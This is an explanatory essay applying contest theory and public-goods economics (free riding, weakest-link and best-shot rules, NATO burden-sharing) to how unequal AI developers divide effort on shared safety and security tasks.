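# Unequal contributions within coalitions of AI developers pursuing a shared safety or defence goal

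## Coalitions, contests and the four ways members can be unequal

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, researchers and capital, but they also face some common dangers. An attacker who learns to break into one developer's systems can often try the same method on the next, and a technique for keeping a very capable model under control would help every firm that trains one. Developers therefore sometimes act as a coalition, which is a set of developers or partners who work towards a shared goal while each decides how much to give. Members may give money, computing power, staff time or access to a model, or they may delay a release, and some give far more than others.

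Economists and political scientists have studied unequal contributions of this kind since the 1960s, mostly in military alliances, lobbies and labour unions, and writers on AI later adopted their concepts. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a review he wrote with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) separates problems where each actor's interest mostly matches the group's, such as developing a common platform, from races, where the two diverge. He also separates problems where success depends mainly on one actor's effort from those that require many actors to contribute, and unequal contributions start to matter with this second distinction.

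### Two developers and one attacker

Suppose two developers, A and B, defend against the same attacker. A's stake, the amount it would lose if the attacker won, is 3 units of money, and B's is 1. Economists treat this as a contest, in which the sides spend effort they cannot get back, and more effort raises a side's chance of success. The model has four steps.

1. Each member i chooses an effort x_i. All participants choose at the same time and independently.
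2. An impact function combines the members' efforts into the coalition's total impact, h. In the simplest case efforts add up, so h = x_A + x_B. (Under other rules one member's effort is worth more when the other also contributes.)
3. A contest success function turns impact into a probability. If the threat has strength R, the coalition succeeds with probability p = h/(h + R).
4. Each member's payoff is the probability of success times its stake, minus the cost of its effort: p·y_i − x_i^α/α. The exponent α sets how fast further effort grows dearer.

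The formula in step 3 comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to describe competition for political favours. It works like a lottery in which each unit of impact is a ticket. A coalition as strong as the threat wins half the time, and one three times as strong wins three-quarters of the time. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) gives the general version, which raises both sides' impacts to a power r. At r = 1 it is the lottery. As r grows without limit, it becomes an auction in which the stronger side is certain to win and neither side recovers its effort.

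*The Effect of Within-Group Inequality in a Conflict Against a Unitary Threat* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2012) applies the model to a group that faces a single outside opponent. The opponent also chooses its effort, R, and if it wins, it takes everything the members were defending. In the example, the opponent therefore stands to gain 3 + 1 = 4.

To solve the model, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. Let α = 2, so that effort x costs x²/2 and one more unit costs x. One more unit of effort raises the coalition's chance of success by R/(h + R)². Each member stops where that gain, multiplied by its stake, equals the cost of the extra unit:

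- A chooses x_A = 3R/(h + R)².
- B chooses x_B = R/(h + R)².
- The attacker, by the same reasoning, chooses R = 4h/(h + R)².

Adding the two members' efforts gives h = 4R/(h + R)², which holds together with the attacker's condition only when h = R = 1. A contributes 0.75, B contributes 0.25, and the coalition succeeds half the time. A's share of the effort equals its share of the stakes, three-quarters, but A bears 90% of the coalition's total cost because cost rises faster than effort.

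These numbers are a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the theory assumes that everyone is self-interested, fully rational and right about what the others will do. Sheremeta reports that people in laboratory group contests spend well above the equilibrium amount, up to five times as much in some experiments. Most of the theory's predictions about direction (who gives more, and what happens when the rules change) hold up better.

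### Why members give too little

Success in this contest is a public good for the members. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, count a good as public if it has either of two properties: those who did not contribute cannot feasibly be kept from enjoying it, or supplying it to one more member costs little or nothing. Success has both properties, because the same p enters A's payoff and B's, whatever each of them contributed.

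That invites free riding, which means giving less because others' efforts also bring the benefit. With the attacker fixed at R = 1, B would choose an effort of about 0.47 if it stood alone. When A already gives 0.75, extra effort from B improves the odds less, so B cuts back to 0.25. Free riding has a limit, since a member that relies too much on its teammates may lose the prize along with them. Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), in *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, treat that trade-off as central to group conflict.

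To measure the loss in the example, suppose one manager chose both efforts to maximise the members' combined payoff, with the attacker still free to respond. Each member would give about 0.70, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 59%, and the combined payoff would rise from 1.69 to 1.86. But B's payoff would fall from 0.47 to 0.34, because it would be putting in a lot of effort to protect mostly A's assets. B therefore has good reason to refuse this plan unless A compensates it.

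The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. In a large group, rational and self-interested members will not contribute at all unless somebody compels them or offers them a separate reward for doing so. Small groups often manage something, but usually less than would be best for the group, and the members with the most at stake tend to contribute more than their share. His later encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), explains that each member of a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, and each member of a group of a million receives a millionth. Two large firms, however, can each see what the other does, and they have a reason to keep bargaining until they reach the outcome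 that is best for them jointly. A coalition of a few frontier developers is much closer to the two-firm case than to the group of a million.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. A company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety. The paper also applies Olson's idea of a privileged group to states. In such a group, at least one actor has enough resources and enough to gain that it will provide the good whatever others do. The paper warns that great powers acting separately may feed a race that undoes some of the benefit. A dominant developer could likewise provide the good in a coalition, though this extends the paper's argument beyond states.

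Their word "global" points to a gap in the contest model, which counts only the members' stakes. Repairing a flaw in widely used software also protects people outside the coalition, but members ignore this benefit when choosing their effort. Even the manager's plan above would then involve too little effort for society as a whole.

Stakes can also be negative. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, study regions that compete to host an airport, which some residents want for the jobs and others oppose because of the noise. In their model, a player who would be harmed by the group's victory never helps the group and may work to sabotage it. A developer that expects to lose more than it gains from a common pause would be in that position, and it would be a mistake to count it as a member with a small positive stake.

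### Attackers respond, technical problems do not

In the example, the attacker chose R, but many dangers that developers face involve no attacker. One is the unsolved technical problem of verifying that a model will follow instructions in situations its developers never tried. This problem is equally hard however many people work on it. For a fixed hazard like this, R is a constant.

The predictions for a fixed hazard differ from those for an attacker. If everything at stake doubles in value, so that A now has 6 to lose and B has 2, the members work harder against a fixed hazard of R = 1, and their chance of success rises from 50% to 58%. Against the attacker it stays at 50%, because the attacker also has twice as much to win and raises its effort by the same proportion as the coalition.

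This result depends on the attacker gaining exactly what the members lose, but thieves often gain less than their victims lose. With the original stakes, an attacker who valued the prize at 1 instead of 4 would fight less hard, and the coalition would succeed two-thirds of the time.

Some of the older theory fits fixed hazards better than attackers. Olson and Zeckhauser draw a curve for each ally showing how its defence spending depends on what the other allies spend, and find the outcome where the curves cross, but they draw no curve for the enemy. Their account of how allies divide a burden can still be right when an enemy reacts, but predicting whether the alliance wins also requires modelling the enemy's choice. Cybersecurity involves both fixed hazards and attackers, since the flaws already in a piece of software are a fixed stock, while the people searching for them adjust to the defence.

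### Stakes, ability, resources and effort

When people say that a coalition is unequal, they may have any of four things in mind.

Members differ in stakes when success is worth more to some of them than to others. They differ in ability when one member must do more work than another to have the same impact. A developer with a strong model for finding software flaws may do in a day what takes a partner's staff a month. Sheremeta allows for this by giving each player its own cost function. Resources limit what a member can give. A firm with four security engineers can lend at most four, however much it cares about the result. Effort is what members actually give. Differences in stakes, ability and resources exist before the contest begins and cause differences in effort.

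The distinction matters because different causes can produce the same pattern of contributions. The table shows the solution to the same contest for four coalitions, each with total stakes of 4. In every case α = 2 and members' efforts are added together.

| How A and B differ | A's effort | B's effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference: each has a stake of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
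| Stakes: A has 3, B has 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Ability: equal stakes, but effort costs B three times as much | 0.61 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Resources: equal stakes and costs, but B can give at most 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 45% |

In the last three rows A gives three times as much as B, so the contributions alone don't show why they are unequal. The remedy depends on the cause. If B has reached a ceiling, A can lend it staff or computing power, and once the ceiling is gone the coalition is back in the top row. If B has less to lose, raising its ceiling changes nothing, because B was already giving less than it could.

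Terminology can also obscure the cause of unequal contributions. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages describe members as richer or poorer, but in their model a member's income is what the attacker would take, and no budget limits anyone's effort. Their results about income are therefore about stakes rather than resources. Applying them to a coalition of large and small companies requires assuming that the larger company also has more to lose from the particular threat.

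### Two claims in one sentence

"Unequal contributions reduce success" can mean that the same total effort achieves less when members divide it unevenly. It can also mean that a coalition whose members differ from the start does worse than a coalition of equals once every member has chosen how much to contribute. One claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose the two members' efforts are mild complements, worth slightly more when both contribute, and the burden of effort rises only gently (h = (x_A^γ + x_B^γ)^(1/γ) with γ = 0.8, and α = 1.2; with γ = 1, efforts simply add). If both members have a stake of 2, each gives 0.31 and the coalition succeeds 43% of the time. If A's stake is 3 and B's is 1, A gives 0.72, B gives less than 0.05, and the coalition succeeds 45% of the time.

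The claim about division holds in this case, because the unequal pair would have had 11% more impact if it had split its total effort evenly. But the claim about members fails, because A's larger stake raised the pair's total effort to 23% above that of the equal pair, which more than made up for the uneven split. For some other values of γ and α, the loss from the uneven split outweighs the gain from the extra effort.

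If a security audit goes better when several firms share the work, that is evidence about how to divide the work, but it does not show that the firms should have started out equal. To test that, a researcher would have to hold the total stakes constant, vary how the members share them, and let each member choose its effort again under each split. Comparing the recorded contributions of real coalitions cannot test this, because the records mix the effect of the division with the effect of whatever caused it.

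## How members' efforts combine: substitutes, complements, weakest link and best shot

In the last example, an even split would have given the unequal pair 11% more impact. For other tasks an even split could gain nothing, gain far more or do harm, depending on the impact function. For a coalition of m members, the two-member formula from that example becomes

h = (x_1^γ + x_2^γ + … + x_m^γ)^(1/γ)

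The combined effort is found by raising each member's effort to the power γ, adding the results, and raising the total to the power 1/γ. At γ = 1, this is the simple sum, so one member's effort can fully replace another's. Below 1, efforts are complements, and the lower γ is, the more the value of each member's effort depends on what the others do. The combined effort approaches the smallest individual effort as γ goes to minus infinity (the weakest link) and the largest as γ goes to infinity (the best shot).

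### Ten units of effort, split two ways

Suppose two developers give 10 units of effort between them, either 5 each or 8 from one and 2 from the other. At γ = 0.5, the even split has an impact of (√5 + √5)² = 20 and the uneven split has an impact of (√8 + √2)² = 18. The last two columns of the table show the impact gained per unit of extra effort when a small amount is added to the uneven split.

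| Rule | Impact of 5 and 5 | Impact of 8 and 2 | Gain if the larger giver adds | Gain if the smaller giver adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (γ → −∞) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong complements (γ = −1) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Complements (γ = 0.5) | 20 | 18 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Sum (γ = 1) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest effort counts most (γ = 2) | 7.1 | 8.2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Best shot (γ → ∞) | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

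Impact can be compared only within a row, because its units change with γ. The uneven split reduces the coalition's impact by 60% under the weakest link and by 10% at γ = 0.5. It has no effect under the sum and raises impact by 60% under the best shot.

A member's contribution is helpful when γ is between 0 and 1, and indispensable when γ is negative. If one developer gave all 10 units and the other gave none, impact would be 10 at γ = 0.5, half of what the even split achieves, and zero at any negative γ.

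The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−γ), measures how readily one member's effort can replace another's. Suppose a coordinator buys effort from both developers and wants a given impact at the lowest cost. If the price of B's effort rises 1% relative to A's, the coordinator should raise the ratio of A's effort to B's by 2% when γ = 0.5, by 0.5% when γ = −1, and not at all under the weakest link. Above γ = 1 the measure no longer applies, because the cheapest plan is to have one developer do everything. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) uses the same elasticity to work out how the organiser of a team should divide pay. The best contract gives much higher pay to the members whose effort counts for more when efforts are close substitutes, and nearly equal pay to everyone when they are strong complements.

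### From public goods to computer security

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link and best-shot rules into the theory of public goods in 1983. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) described a simple way to get intermediate cases, which is to rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add them. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum, and if only the smallest contribution has any weight, it is the weakest link. With a weight of 1 on the smaller effort and 0.5 on the larger, efforts of 5 and 5 yield 7.5, while 8 and 2 yield 6. Economists call a good "weaker-link" when smaller contributions count more but larger ones still help, and "better-shot" when the reverse is true. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions can bring about more cooperation on both.

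Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. He illustrates the rules with a city wall. If the builders all strengthen one wall, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest stretch, the city's safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot. He notes that many real systems mix these cases.

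In Varian's model, each agent i gains v_i if the system works and bears a cost of c_i per unit of effort. Under the sum, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the others free ride. This is more extreme than the earlier example, where B still gave 0.25 because each further unit of effort cost more than the last. Under the weakest link, the agent with the lowest ratio sets the limit, since nobody gains by exceeding the smallest effort. Any common level up to that limit, including zero, is an equilibrium, so members may get stuck at a low level because they are all cautious. If one agent moves first and the other sees its choice, only the highest of these equilibria remains.

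Varian also concludes that adding agents makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule, if agents value the system equally but differ in their costs. Reliability depends on the agent with the lowest cost under the sum rule and the agent with the highest cost under the weakest-link rule, and a larger group is more likely to include agents with very low or very high costs. Recruiting widely to protect a weakest-link system may therefore make it easier to attack, unless the new members were already part of the system.

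### Complementarity matters when members differ

Complementarity does not necessarily prevent free riding, even though a member whose effort is indispensable can't leave the work to others. *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2013) shows that if the members of each group have the same stakes and the same efficiency, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one member's effort can replace another's, has no effect on the equilibrium.

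In Tullock's lottery, a coalition's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the sides' impacts, so a member deciding whether to work harder cares about the percentage by which the coalition's impact would rise. When two alike members each give 5 and one raises its effort by 1%, impact rises by about 0.5% whether γ is 1, 0.5 or −1. Complementarity makes the effect of a member's effort depend more on its partner's effort, but when both contribute equally, a small percentage rise in one member's effort still raises impact by half that percentage. Complementarity therefore changes neither the incentive to work nor the incentive to free ride in this case.

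*Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2010), an earlier version of the article, needed the further condition that the groups be of equal size. In the formula above, m members who each give x have an impact of m^(1/γ)·x, so changing γ also changes how productive a group of a given size is. If two members with stakes of 2 each face a single attacker with a stake of 4, and the cost of effort is linear (α = 1), the coalition succeeds 33% of the time at γ = 1, 50% at γ = 0.5 and 11% at γ = −1. The incentive to free ride is the same in all three cases. Near γ = 0 the effect becomes absurd. In a contest of eleven members against ten, the larger group goes from almost certain to lose to almost certain to win as γ moves from just below zero to just above it.

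The paper mentions a rescaled version of the function, which multiplies impact by m^((γ−1)/γ). The impact of an equal split then equals total effort, and the coalition in the example succeeds 33% of the time at every γ. The original formula instead uses one member working alone as its baseline. Which version is right depends on the task. The original is appropriate if dividing the work brings a real gain, for example if two specialised laboratories achieve twice as much with 10 units of effort as one laboratory would.

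When stakes differ, γ matters even after rescaling. With linear costs, the coalition behaves like a single contestant whose stake is an average of its members' stakes, and γ determines which kind of average. For stakes of 3 and 1, the average is 3 (the maximum) as γ approaches 1, 2 (the ordinary mean) at γ = 0.5, and about 1.6 at γ = −1. Against an attacker with a stake of 4, the coalition's chances of success are 43%, 33% and 29% respectively. For stakes of 2 and 2, every kind of average is 2, so γ makes no difference when members are alike.

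The member with the larger stake is willing to work hard, but under strong complementarity its extra effort achieves little while its partner holds back, so it holds back too. The 2010 version could not give a general result about how γ affects the winning chances of such mixed groups. The published article shows that stronger complementarity makes members' efforts more similar and lowers these groups' chances of winning.

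This seems to conflict with *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), which predicted that free riding would be least under the weakest link and greatest under the best shot, and confirmed this in experiments. But those experiments concern the supply of a public good, with no rival group to beat. A group can also reduce the gap between its members' efforts by having the keen ones do less.

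### When attackers and defenders combine efforts differently

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel give every group the same impact function, but a thief and the firms guarding against the theft face different tasks. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study a contest in which the attacking group's impact is the largest effort by any one member and the defending group's impact is the smallest. In their software example, virus writers need only one successful virus, since one infected component can compromise a whole system.

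Suppose each attacker values success at 4 and each of two defenders has a stake of 2. As in Varian's model, there are many equilibria with low defensive effort. The paper selects the one in which no group of members on the same side could do better by changing their efforts together. In that equilibrium, one attacker exerts an effort of 0.89, the other attackers exert none, each defender exerts 0.44, and the defence holds a third of the time. Adding eight identical defenders would leave those odds unchanged but raise total defensive effort fivefold.

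If the defenders' stakes are 3 and 1, the member with a stake of 1 sets the common level of effort, and the defence holds only 20% of the time. If their efforts could be added together, the member with a stake of 3 would supply all the effort, and the defence would hold 43% of the time. A coalition with one strongly motivated member therefore gains a lot if it can change the task so that this member's effort substitutes for the others'.

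Under the best shot, the attacker who contributes need not be the one with the most to gain. Varian assumes that the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio contributes, but Chowdhury and Topolyan show that this is only one possibility. For example, if the defenders' lowest stake is 2 and the attackers value the prize at 4 and 3, the attacker who values it at 3 may act alone while the other free rides.

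These odds depend on the assumption that the contest is a lottery. In Varian's sketch of an attacker, the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, and one side may give up entirely. If the cost of defence is low enough relative to its benefit, the defender does just enough to make attack pointless. *Best-shot versus weakest-link in political lobbying* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) treats the contest as an auction that the stronger side wins for certain, and members choose their efforts at random. In one type of equilibrium, best-shot members choose the highest effort with positive probability, and weakest-link members do the same with the lowest.

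The same organisation can also face different rules for different tasks. When intelligence agencies hunt for a terrorist plot, only one of them needs to uncover it, but when they guard a country against attacks, one failure is enough to let one through.

### Five safety tasks

An alignment method is a technique for making a model do what its developers intend. If several developers work on the same alignment problem and the one with the best method publishes it, their efforts combine in a way that is close to best shot, because the others can easily copy that method and a weaker one adds almost nothing. Barbieri and colleagues make a similar point about legal briefs that outside parties submit to appeal courts. More than 150 such briefs supported one side or the other in the 2012 US Supreme Court case on the Affordable Care Act, but a brief that repeats an argument adds very little, however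 much work went into it.

Research efforts can also be complements, as when one laboratory designs a method and another builds the tests that show whether it works. Chowdhury and Topolyan distinguish between parallel and complementary efforts in commercial research. A firm depends on its best team when its teams work in parallel, and on its weakest when specialised teams work in sequence.

A pooled research fund is the clearest case of a sum, because the recipient can spend one member's dollar just as well as another's, even when one member gives 80% of the money. But the fund's rules can make it work like a weakest link. If a large developer promises to match its partners' gifts dollar for dollar, the fund receives twice what the partners give, up to the large developer's limit, so the partners' gifts determine the total. A project with a minimum cost is another exception, because contributions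 that total less than the minimum achieve nothing.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. When several firms hold the same weights, such as a developer and the companies that host its model, protection is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy. Extra security at the best-protected firm does not help once the thief has turned to another. If each firm held a different model and the thief wanted a particular one, this would not be a weakest-link problem, because each firm's security would protect only its own model. The weakest link would still matter if the thief would accept any model of similar ability.

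Varian's analysis of liability suggests why a common standard suits weakest-link tasks. When safety depends on the sum of efforts, a court can get the efficient result by making the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the harm to others. When safety depends on the weakest effort, making one party pay for every failure is generally not enough, because every party has to do its part. The court must set a level of due care and make whoever falls below it pay.

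Efforts to find software flaws combine in a way that lies between a sum and a best shot. Only one team needs to find a particular flaw, so two teams that search the same code duplicate much of their work, while teams that search different programs add to each other's results. For patching, which means repairing the flaw and installing the repair, the way efforts combine depends on whether an intruder can move from one user's machine to the rest. If so, one neglected machine can undo everyone else's work. If not, each installed patch protects one more user, and the efforts add up.

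Finding and patching software flaws are also strong complements. If a coalition finds 100 flaws a month but can repair only 30, a better search model will not increase the number repaired. Project Glasswing combines both tasks, with one developer supplying the model and many partners fixing the software.

Restraint in development speed is the hardest contribution to classify, because how developers' efforts combine depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each of two developers independently runs a 10% risk of causing a disaster that would harm everyone. The chance that neither causes one is 81%. That chance rises to 90.25% if both slow down enough to halve their risk, and to 90% if one removes its risk entirely while the other changes nothing. In this case, their efforts nearly add together. But if the danger begins when any developer first builds a system with a certain ability,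 restraint is a weakest-link contribution, since four out of five developers could wait a year and the danger might still begin at almost the same time because the fifth did not wait.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports the weakest-link view of care in general, arguing that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. It adds that good intentions do not remove the problem, because when actors with imperfect knowledge each decide alone whether to take a risky step, the chance that at least one takes it by mistake rises with their number. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of misjudging the step as safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 41%.

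Other safety efforts can also lead laboratories to race faster. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when every laboratory must put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing laboratories raise the share for research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The faster race offsets only part of the safety gain, so risk still falls. Across the cases with more productive safety work, it cancels 26–34% of the improvement. A coalition that counts only its members' safety spending would therefore overstate their contribution.

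### Several rules within one coalition

Inventing an alignment method is a best-shot task because one developer can do it alone, but the benefit also depends on other developers using the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. Adoption efforts may add up, if each safer model removes some risk, or depend on the weakest link, if one unsafe model can do the damage. It might therefore make sense for a coalition to let one member lead the research, but not to let one member do most of the adoption.

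Protecting weights also involves several of these rules. Guarding the copies is a weakest-link task, but detecting a thief who attacks one firm after another is closer to a best shot, provided that the first firm to notice warns the others in time. A member with an excellent monitoring team can therefore help its partners by telling them what to look for, even though it can't guard their buildings.

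The rule can also depend on the level at which one describes a task. Suppose two firms hold the same model weights. Firm A has two security engineers who each contribute 4 units of effort, and firm B has two who each contribute 1. If engineers in the same firm can substitute for each other, their efforts add up to 8 at A and 2 at B. Only the smaller firm total counts towards protection, so protection is 2. Within firm A, one engineer could contribute 7 and the other 1 without reducing protection. If A lent 3 units to B, both firms would have 5, and protection would rise to 5 with no increase in total effort.

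## Who contributes: stakes, effort costs and free riding

In the first example, A held three-quarters of the stakes and supplied three-quarters of the effort. The two shares matched only because α was 2 and efforts added up. The two developers would divide the work differently if the cost curve were different or their efforts were complementary.

### From stakes to effort

Each member compares what one more unit of effort would bring it with what that unit would cost.

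1. The extra unit raises the coalition's impact by (h/x_i)^(1−γ). This equals 1 when efforts simply add up. When they are complements, it is larger for a member that has given less.
2. Each extra unit of impact raises the chance of success by R/(h + R)².
3. Multiplying that rise by the member's stake, y_i, gives its value to the member.
4. The extra unit of effort costs x_i^(α−1).

The member stops where the gain equals the cost:

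y_i · R/(h + R)² · (h/x_i)^(1−γ) = x_i^(α−1)

Moving the member's own effort to one side gives x_i^(α−γ) = K·y_i, where K = R·h^(1−γ)/(h + R)². K depends only on the coalition's total impact and the strength of the threat, so it is the same for every member. Each member's effort is therefore proportional to y_i^(1/(α−γ)), and for two members

x_A/x_B = (y_A/y_B)^(1/(α−γ))

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages derive the same rule in different notation. Since K cancels out, the split doesn't depend on how strong the threat is, or on whether it is an attacker or a fixed hazard.

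The difference α − γ determines how much more effort the larger member makes than its partner. A high α restrains the larger member by making further effort expensive, and a low γ does so by making further effort less useful while the partner is contributing less. Suppose A has a stake of 6 and B a stake of 2, so A holds 75% of the total. If efforts add up and α = 1.5, the exponent is 2 and A contributes 3² = 9 times as much as B, or 90% of the effort. The table shows this case and others.

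| How efforts combine | Cost exponent | A's share of effort | A's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 1) | α = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Sum (γ = 1) | α = 1.5 | 90% | 96% |
| Sum (γ = 1) | α = 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Sum (γ = 1) | α = 3 | 63% | 84% |
| Complements (γ = 0.5) | α = 1.5 | 75% | 84% |
| Strong complements (γ = −1) | α = 1.5 | 61% | 66% |

### When only the highest stake counts

In the first row, B contributes nothing, like the free riders in Varian's model of computer systems. The economist Kyung Hwan Baik showed that in a group contest, only the members with the highest stake contribute if efforts add up and each unit of effort costs the same as the last. Lee and Song, in *Optimal Group Contest*, call this an extreme free-riding problem.

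To see why, suppose each unit of effort costs 1, A's stake is 6 and B's is 2. A keeps contributing until one more unit would raise the chance of success by a sixth, which is worth 1 to A. At that point, one more unit from B would also raise the chance by a sixth, but this is worth only a third to B, so B contributes nothing. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel point out that two members with different stakes cannot both be content with a positive effort. If several members tie for the highest stake, the model determines their total effort but not how they divide it.

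Even a small difference in stakes produces this outcome. With stakes of 4.1 and 3.9, the member with the stake of 3.9 would still give nothing. However, people with low stakes do contribute in laboratory contests. Sheremeta (2011) found in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* that all players gave significantly more than theory predicts when each group's efforts were added together.

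A limit on A's effort leads B to contribute only if the limit is very low. Against an attacker with a stake of 8, A would give 1.47 without a limit, and B gives nothing once A gives 0.32 or more. If A could give at most 1.0, B would therefore still give nothing. If A could give at most 0.2, B would add 0.12.

Every member of an active coalition contributes something if the marginal cost of effort rises at all or if efforts are at all complementary. With rising marginal costs, the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, and with complementary efforts it has a large effect. Some members' contributions can still be very small. At γ = 1 and α = 1.1, the exponent is 10 and A contributes about 59,000 times as much as B, so for practical purposes Baik's result also holds when costs are nearly linear.

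Stakes explain much less when only the best effort in each group counts. Barbieri and colleagues model such a contest as an auction and find equilibria in which any number of identical members are active while the rest do nothing. With two rival groups and two active members in each, an active member expects a payoff of a third of the prize's value and an inactive one expects half. All members have the same stake, so who works depends on what each expects the others to do.

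### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser set out to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same constant price. Big Atlantis values defence more and buys the amount it wants. Little Atlantis then already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none.

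The outcome is less extreme when a country that has already given up a lot for defence becomes less willing to give up more, but the burden still isn't proportional to size. If Big Atlantis has twice the population and income of its ally and spends exactly twice as much, another unit of defence is still worth twice as much to Big Atlantis as to its ally, but costs both the same. Big Atlantis will therefore want to spend more, or its ally will want to spend less, or both.

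Olson and Zeckhauser test this on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among 97 members of the United Nations, they also find that larger economies tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, or to exceed them by more (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.77 in one dataset and 0.44 in another, though the second was not statistically significant.

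These tests use national income in place of stakes, which nobody could observe. A high correlation shows that larger economies gave a larger percentage of their income, but it shows that their share of the spending exceeded their share of the benefits only if benefits rise roughly in line with income. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than one further away. Contributions were also difficult to count, and European allies later objected that much American military spending served purposes outside Europe.

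A comparison within NATO gives stronger evidence. Each ally paid for most of its own forces, but the allies shared the cost of common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages. By the paper's figures for 1960, the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and paid 74% of their military spending, but only 37% of the infrastructure costs. The same countries, with the same incomes, divided the two kinds of cost very differently.

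The model predicts this difference. Suppose A and B have stakes of 6 and 2, each unit costs 1, and A pays 75% of that cost and B 25%. A will want to continue until another unit raises the chance of success by only an eighth, since an eighth of 6 is 0.75, A's share of the cost. B will want to stop at the same point, since an eighth of 2 is 0.25. This is also the best stopping point for the two together. If each pays for its own units instead, both stop too early, and B stops first.

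The NATO comparison is an imperfect test of cost sharing, however, because the pipelines and depots were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave many of the smaller allies further reasons to pay. A sharing rule also has to fit each member. Nitzan and Ueda (2016), in *Selective Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests*, show that if members' stakes differ, no rule that treats everyone's contributions alike can induce the best effort from each of them. NATO avoided this problem by negotiating a separate percentage for each country.

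### Private benefits and indispensable partners

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14, but it spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, more than any other member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was using troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola. Portugal had its own reasons to pay for those troops, though they may also have added to NATO's strength.

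Private benefits, which go only to the contributor, reduce free riding, and they can do so even when they come from disagreements among the members. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that an alliance whose members distrust one another may have larger forces, though it will coordinate them less well. In the linear example, B's share of the common benefit covers a third of the cost of its first unit, so B will contribute if private benefits cover the rest. A software company that joins a search for security flaws may get such benefits by repairing its own products or training its own staff.

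According to Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, Jack Hirshleifer also objected that Olson's argument depends on contributions adding up. If the smallest contribution instead sets the level of protection for everyone (the "weakest link" case), B's low stake would limit what both parties give. Olson and Zeckhauser's account therefore fits a pooled fund much better than the protection of model weights held by several firms.

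They also recognise an exception in wartime. A country desperate for security may respond to its ally's help by buying more security rather than saving money. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising.

A large member might try to force the others to contribute by threatening to withdraw. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt this would work, because the large member would lose the most from carrying out the threat. It would also gain little if the threat succeeded, since a small ally can add little. A developer that supplies most of a coalition's security work and depends on the same software as its partners would be in this position.

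### Who exploits whom?

Olson called this pattern "the exploitation of the great by the small". The phrase fits if one compares costs with benefits, as Olson and Zeckhauser do, because A then carries more than its share in every row of the table except the last.

In the contest model, A, the member with the larger stake, spends more per unit of stake than B whenever γ is positive, however steeply costs rise. Each member's spending is proportional to its stake multiplied by the fraction of the coalition's impact that depends on its effort, which is x_i^γ divided by the sum of all members' x^γ. That fraction is larger for the larger giver when γ is positive but larger for the smaller giver when γ is negative, in which case B spends more per unit of stake. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages compare this spending to a voluntary tax on what members are defending, with a rate that rises with a member's stake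 when γ is positive and falls when γ is negative.

Comparing effort with stakes can give the opposite answer. A's share of effort exceeds its share of stakes only when α − γ is less than 1. At γ = 1 and α = 3, A holds 75% of the stakes and contributes 63% of the effort, but bears 84% of the cost. A would therefore seem to give too little to an observer who counted engineer-hours, but too much to one who counted what those hours cost each firm.

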